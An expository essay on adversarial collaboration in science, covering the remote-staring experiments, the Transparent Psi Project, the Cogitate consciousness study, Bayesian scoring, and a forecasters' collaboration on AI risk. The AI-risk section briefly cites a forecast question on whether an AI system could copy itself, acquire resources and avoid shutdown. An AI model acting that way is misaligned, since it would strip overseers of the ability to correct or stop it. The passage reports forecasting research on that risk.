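George Price wanted hostile witnesses to watch believers carry out an experiment. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views design the study together and agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean. This should help most with the third premise (agreement on what each hypothesis predicts) and the fifth (trust in the report). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice from 2001 and hoped it would be part of his legacy. His lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* has the motto "People don't change their minds," and he did not expect the practice to convert anyone.

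*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most described only minor personal conflicts, and they thought the extra work at the start had improved the results. The projects seldom produced a clear winner. More often, the two sides understood the problem better after combining their views. The survey covered only people who had finished a collaboration, so it doesn't show how many others broke down.

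### Staring through a camera

Many people say they can feel it when someone stares at them from behind. Experimenters test this by having one person watch another on closed-circuit television at randomly chosen times, while electrodes on the second person's hand record the skin's electrical activity, which changes with arousal. In the early 1990s Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, ran experiments of this kind and found no effect. Marilyn Schlitz, who thinks the evidence supports some psychic abilities, ran one and found an effect.

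In October 1995, Wiseman and Schlitz both worked in Wiseman's laboratory at the University of Hertfordshire, using the same equipment, the same written procedure and participants from the same pool (*Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring*, 1997). Each tested 16 people in 32 trials of 30 seconds. In half of the trials the experimenter stared at the person on a screen, and in the other half looked away. A colleague had prepared the random trial orders, and the experimenter picked one only after leaving the participant's room, which was about 20 metres from the monitor.

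Schlitz's participants reacted differently when she stared at them, but Wiseman's did not react differently when he stared at them. Schlitz and Wiseman repeated the comparison in her laboratory with 35 participants each and got the same pattern. A third joint study found no effect for either researcher.

| Joint study | People per experimenter | Effect size, Schlitz | Effect size, Wiseman |
|---|---|---|---|
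| First (published 1997) | 16 | 0.50 (p = 0.04) | 0.11 (p = 0.64) |
| Second (1999) | 35 | 0.33 (p = 0.05) | 0.07 (p = 0.69) |
| Third (2006) | 25 and 26 | −0.03 (p = 0.87) | −0.07 (p = 0.72) |

The effect size is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of people, which makes studies of different sizes comparable. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if staring does nothing.

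The first two studies are weaker evidence than they look. In 1997 Schlitz's result was significant and Wiseman's was not, but a direct comparison of their two sets of participants found no significant difference (p = 0.17). If we treat the test statistics as normally distributed and choose the effect size that best fits Schlitz's first two results (about 0.38), those results are roughly 40 times as probable with the effect as without it. That would raise Bo's probability for the effect from 1% to about 30%, which overstates the support for it because we chose the effect size after seeing the data.

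Wiseman's sessions did almost nothing to settle the disagreement, because a sceptic expected him to find no effect, and so did a believer who thought that the effect depends on the experimenter. His results therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 between those two views. Only Schlitz's sessions could discriminate between them, but the two sides had not agreed what a success there would mean. Wiseman and Schlitz list several possible explanations. Schlitz might be better at drawing out participants' psychic ability, or she might have used her own psychic ability to influence the results. Participants or an experimenter might have cheated, or the procedure might have been flawed, though a flaw should have affected both sets of results.

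The fifth premise was also in doubt. Each experimenter ran sessions alone, and Wiseman and Schlitz acknowledge that their design did not make fraud impossible. To make it harder, each of them copied both experimenters' data from that day onto their own disk every evening. Anyone substituting false readings therefore had to do it the same day, between participants.

### What "the same procedure" left out

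The psychologist Caroline Watt later interviewed both experimenters, first separately and then together. The interviews appear in German in Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz (2005), *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* ("Tacit Knowledge in Remote Staring Research"). They show that Wiseman and Schlitz had been doing quite different things while following the same written procedure.

Schlitz collected herself before a session and usually prayed. She joked with participants and told them that earlier experiments had worked. She asked what alarmed them, so that if someone feared snakes she could use that later. While staring, she said the participant's name and moved her hands, trying to raise her own arousal as well as the participant's. Wiseman made no preparations beyond checking the equipment. He was polite and businesslike, avoided talking about psychic experiences, and found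 the staring extremely boring. After the first few attempts he mostly just looked at the screen. He learned that Schlitz prayed only in the joint interview.

A sceptic can reply that none of this should matter, because the participants were in another room and could not know when anyone was staring. Schlitz conceded that her preparations might be just superstition. But a believer would consider them part of the treatment, which would mean that Wiseman never gave it. The first two studies could not separate the effect of how the experimenter greeted participants from the effect of what the experimenter did while staring.

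The third study tried to determine whether Schlitz's manner with participants or her way of staring had produced the earlier effect. *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) describes its purpose, and the Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005) contain the details. One experimenter greeted each participant and attached the electrodes. Once the participant was inside a steel-walled chamber, the experimenters opened an envelope that named which of them would do the staring. Each of the four combinations of greeter and starer had about 25 participants. The effect should have appeared when Schlitz was the greeter if her manner had produced it, and when she was the starer if her way of staring had.

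All four averages were close to zero, and neither the greeter nor the starer made a detectable difference. When Schlitz did both jobs, as in the earlier studies, the result was about nine times as probable with no effect as with an effect of 0.38. This lowers the combined ratio from about 40 for the earlier studies to about 5 for all three, which leaves Bo at roughly 5%.

The paper suggests that either the first two results came from luck or an unnoticed flaw, or the effect was real and something suppressed it the third time, such as the experimenters losing interest in a task they had done many times. Schlitz, Wiseman and their colleagues predicted that sceptics would prefer the first explanation and believers the second. Sceptics had already responded to the earlier difference between the experimenters. An article from the Center for Inquiry (2000) called an experimenter effect at least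 as mysterious as the staring effect it was supposed to explain, and reported Wiseman's suggestion that people who get negative results may not publish them.

The study was also too small to be decisive. With 25 people in the condition that matched her earlier work, Schlitz had about a 50% chance of getting a significant result even if her effect was as large as before. The team had planned for 35 but ran short of time and money, and cut the total from 140 to 100 before looking at any data.

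The fourth premise held, since two opponents ran three experiments together without falling out. The second and third premises failed because the opponents had not agreed on a figure for how large the effect should be, or for how likely it was to vanish when an experimenter got bored.

### A replication that both camps approved

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. In the first, people saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after the guess. In the 1,560 trials with erotic pictures, people guessed right 53.1% of the time. Even if we choose the best-fitting success rate afterwards, that result is only about 19 times as probable under that rate as under chance. But it appeared in a leading journal, and the argument over how it arose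 did much to start a reform of research methods in psychology.

Other researchers had already tried to repeat the experiment, and when one group found no effect, Bem objected that they had used unsuitable pictures. The Transparent Psi Project aimed to resolve such objections before running its own experiment. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project team invited researchers who had taken part in the debate to revise the plan. The panel had 15 members who accepted a psychic interpretation of Bem's results, including Bem, and 14 who rejected it. After two rounds of review, they agreed that the design was sound and secure against the usual ways of distorting a result. Planning and running this process took about nine months.

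The panel settled on these terms:

- Only the erotic trials would count, and the question was whether people guessed better than chance.
- The team would analyse the data only at fixed points, the first after 37,836 trials and the last after 136,080.
- They would declare a result only if four statistical tests all supported the same side. One was a conventional test that had to rule out either 51% or chance. The other three were Bayes factors that had to reach 25 to 1.
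- They would write a conclusion for each possible outcome before collecting any data.

A *Bayes factor* is a likelihood ratio for hypotheses that leave some quantity unspecified, here how much better than chance people do. Its value depends on how much weight the hypothesis gives each possible success rate, so the panel used three sets of weights. One treated every rate above 50% as equally likely, one came from Bem's 2011 data, and Bem and two colleagues had proposed the third earlier.

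The project guarded against fraud by making tampering easy to detect. The experiment ran on a central server, and each guess went straight into a public online archive that recorded every change. Anyone could watch the results accumulate. Experimenters had to film themselves running a practice session correctly before they could test anyone. Two outside researchers audited the conduct of the study, and a third person audited the software.

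Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people between January 2020 and April 2022. The participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of the 37,836 trials. All four tests favoured chance at the first opportunity, so the team stopped the experiment.

How strongly the result favours chance depends on what it is up against. These ratios follow from the published percentage.

| Success rate that a believer might predict | Likelihood ratio in favour of chance |
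|---|---|
| 53.07% (Bem's figure) | about 10³³ |
| 51% | about 10,000 |
| 50.5% | about 15 |
| 50.2% | about 2 |

The smallest of the three Bayes factors against precognition, from the weights Bem and his colleagues had proposed, was 72. Suppose Ann starts with odds of 100:1 in favor of precognition and accepts those weights. She ends at about 58%, far from the 5% that she and Bo would count as agreement. If she had expected a hit rate of 51% or more, she would have ended well below 5%. Whether this experiment was decisive therefore depends on how small an effect a believer was willing to defend, and the design could not reliably detect a hit rate much below 51%.

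The prepared conclusion is that Bem's procedure is unlikely to yield evidence of extrasensory perception. Both camps could approve it because it leaves open the possibility that the ability exists but is rarer or weaker than the study could detect. They agreed about one experimental procedure and could still disagree about psychic powers in general.

The project also bears on Schlitz's suggestion that the experimenter's attitude matters. Experimenters and laboratory heads filled in a questionnaire about their belief in the paranormal, and neither group's scores predicted how well participants did. Most of the laboratory heads were sceptics, although one scored 23 out of 36. Kekecs and his colleagues also checked whether some participants reliably beat chance while others reliably fell below it, since the two could cancel out in the average. They found no sign of this, as performance on odd-numbered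 trials barely predicted performance on even-numbered ones.

The fifth premise held up very well. The software auditor found that the server had been overwriting its login records every few days, so nobody could check that the team's own list of logins was complete. But the auditor thought undetected tampering very unlikely, because it would also have had to go unnoticed in the public archive and the record of changes to the software.

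### Three more replications

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, including Kekecs, used the agreed procedure again in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025), testing 26,483 people online. They added a control in which a random number generator made the guesses instead of a person, to check that the software did not favour hits or misses.

Their first study again found no precognition. But people had guessed right only 49.48% of the time in 37,836 trials, which suggested an effect in the opposite direction. They registered this as a prediction instead of publishing it as a discovery, and tested it on 127,000 new trials. The rate was 49.65%, with a p-value of 0.013. They then ran a third study, with 217,800 trials, and got 50.07%. This result is well over a thousand times as probable under chance as under a true rate of 49.65%.

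If they had stopped after the second study, believers would have had a confirmed prediction from a procedure that sceptics had approved. Walleczek and his colleagues note that this was a rare event in the field and have not identified its source. They think a statistical false alarm is more plausible than a psychic effect, since the result didn't recur and no accepted theory would explain it.

The episode is a reason for Ann and Bo to agree beforehand on what they will do after a surprising result, since luck can affect even an experiment whose design they both accepted. If settling a disagreement required a likelihood ratio of 1,900, neither of the first two studies would have come close.

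### Two theories of consciousness

In the cases so far, one side expected an effect and the other expected none. The Cogitate Consortium set out to compare two theories that both predicted effects, each backed by prominent scientists. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness is the way a system's parts act on one another as a whole. Its supporters expect the relevant activity mainly towards the back of the brain.

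*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for testing the workspace theory against integrated information theory. Its co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory. Both sides agreed on criteria for passing and failing, and researchers committed to neither theory collected the data. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (2024) paid for this and several similar projects.

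*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or a second and a half. The team measured brain activity with functional MRI, which follows blood flow; magnetoencephalography, which picks up magnetic fields; and electrodes inside the skull, which record activity directly in patients who already have them for medical reasons.

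| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | At the back of the brain, and adding prefrontal data should not help | In the prefrontal cortex too | In both, but the prefrontal cortex carried little about some features |
| How does activity change over time? | It lasts as long as the picture does | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no second burst in the prefrontal cortex |
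| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and some between frontal and early visual areas |

Each theory made some correct predictions but failed on one that its supporters had treated as important. The consortium declined to name a winner. The first results had come out at a conference in June 2023, and Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) had already reported that the contest had no winner but had arguably made progress.

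The two sides then read the same data differently. A defender of the workspace theory can suppose that viewers hardly registered the moment a picture vanished, since its duration didn't matter to them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, argues that insensitive instruments, at least, can't explain the missing burst, because other parts of the brain responded when the picture vanished and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared. The review adds that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation. A defender of integrated information theory can suppose that the electrodes, which doctors place for medical reasons, were too sparse to catch the synchrony. This is Duhem's problem again, and the agreed criteria did not remove it because they did not specify how probable each prediction's failure would be if the theory were true.

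A harsher objection came from outside in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They praised the experiment's execution but said that the predictions it tested had little logical connection with the theory's central claims. If they are right, the results would be about as probable whether or not the theory is true, so the experiment could hardly support or refute it. Dehaene and Tononi could agree on a test that they would both accept, but other researchers didn't have to accept it.

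More than 20 theories of consciousness still have serious supporters, according to Quanta Magazine. A contest between two of them can't show whether a third is better, which was Duhem's other complaint about crucial experiments. But it can still affect the others. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that some of them share the workspace theory's prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so that prediction's failure counts against them too.

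Both sides are still using the method. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Tononi is a co-author, and so is Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory. In animals, researchers can record brain activity more directly and interfere with an area to see what changes. Another group is testing integrated information theory against two theories built on the brain's predictions about its surroundings, and *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares all three.

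### Forecasters who disagree about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute studied whether any observation in the near future would bring two opposed groups together. Its earlier tournament had found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters, so in April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from artificial intelligence, according to its full report. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparable) by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their opinions most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources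 and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Discussion did not bring them much closer either.

So the second premise failed, because the two groups could not find an experiment or event within a few years that discriminated well between their views of the century. The question about self-copying systems may not be resolved until 2030, and a reader of the Institute's summary complained that its wording left unclear how hard a task the system would have to perform. The groups were closer on a wider range of harms over a longer period. For severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that many sceptics take the long-run danger seriously.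 A later version of the study, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### Stating priors and likelihoods in advance

Cogitate gave its theories passing and failing marks, and the staring studies had no agreed scoring. *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) proposes replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with a running score. Each side writes its theory as a statistical model that gives a probability to every possible result, including a prior for any quantity the theory leaves open, such as the size of an effect. After the experiment, each model's score is the probability it gave to the observed result, and the ratio of two scores is a Bayes factor. Scores from different experiments can be combined, so a study that is inconclusive by itself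 still adds evidence.

In the staring studies, Schlitz's first two results gave at most about 5.4 bits of evidence for an effect of 0.38, and her third gave about 3.1 bits against it. The total of at most about 2.3 bits in favour is a clearer summary than "two successes and a failure", and it doesn't require deciding whether the third study refuted the first two.

Stating likelihoods in advance would also have shown how much the excuse about boredom weakened the test. If Schlitz had expected the effect to appear whatever her mood, the third result would have counted against it by about nine to one. If she had said beforehand that there was a 30% chance that staleness would suppress the effect completely, the ratio would have been about 2.6 to one. At 90%, it would have been about 1.1 to one, and she and Wiseman would have known before recruiting anyone that the study could hardly count against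 the effect. A believer who picks the figure after seeing the result can choose 90% without penalty.

Suppose, using invented figures for the Cogitate experiment, that the workspace theory gives the second burst a probability of 80%, integrated information theory gives lasting synchrony at the back of the brain 80%, and each theory gives the other's prediction 20%. Neither result appeared. If we treat the two results as independent, each theory gave this outcome a probability of 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. On these figures, the experiment favors neither theory, which is consistent with the consortium's refusal to name a winner.

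Suppose a third model gives each prediction only a 20% chance of coming true. It gives the observed outcome, in which both predictions failed, a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the evidence favours it over each theory by four to one. A pass-or-fail scheme that compares only the two rivals would miss this. But someone has to specify the third model, because the claim that some other theory is right is not enough to predict what the brain will do.

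The advance figures would also have limited the arguments afterwards. If the burst had not appeared, a workspace theorist who had committed to 80% could not have claimed that it only ever had a 50% chance, which would cut the likelihood ratio against the theory from 4:1 to 1.6:1. Critics of integrated information theory would still have objected that the 80% did not follow from the theory, and stating a number makes that objection more precise without answering it.

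The Transparent Psi Project had already done most of what Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston recommend. It also ran into the main difficulty, which is that the score depends on the prior for the effect size. If the two sides disagree on that prior, the third premise fails unless, like the panel, they require several priors to lead to the same conclusion.

Their proposal helps less when people distrust the report. A side could include a probability of faked data in its model, but the Bayes factor would then only reflect the ceiling. Raising the ceiling requires safeguards such as the public archive.

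Stating their likelihoods in advance would have made almost no difference to the forecasters. They had in effect already done so by estimating how far each answer would move them, and they expected no answer to move them far.
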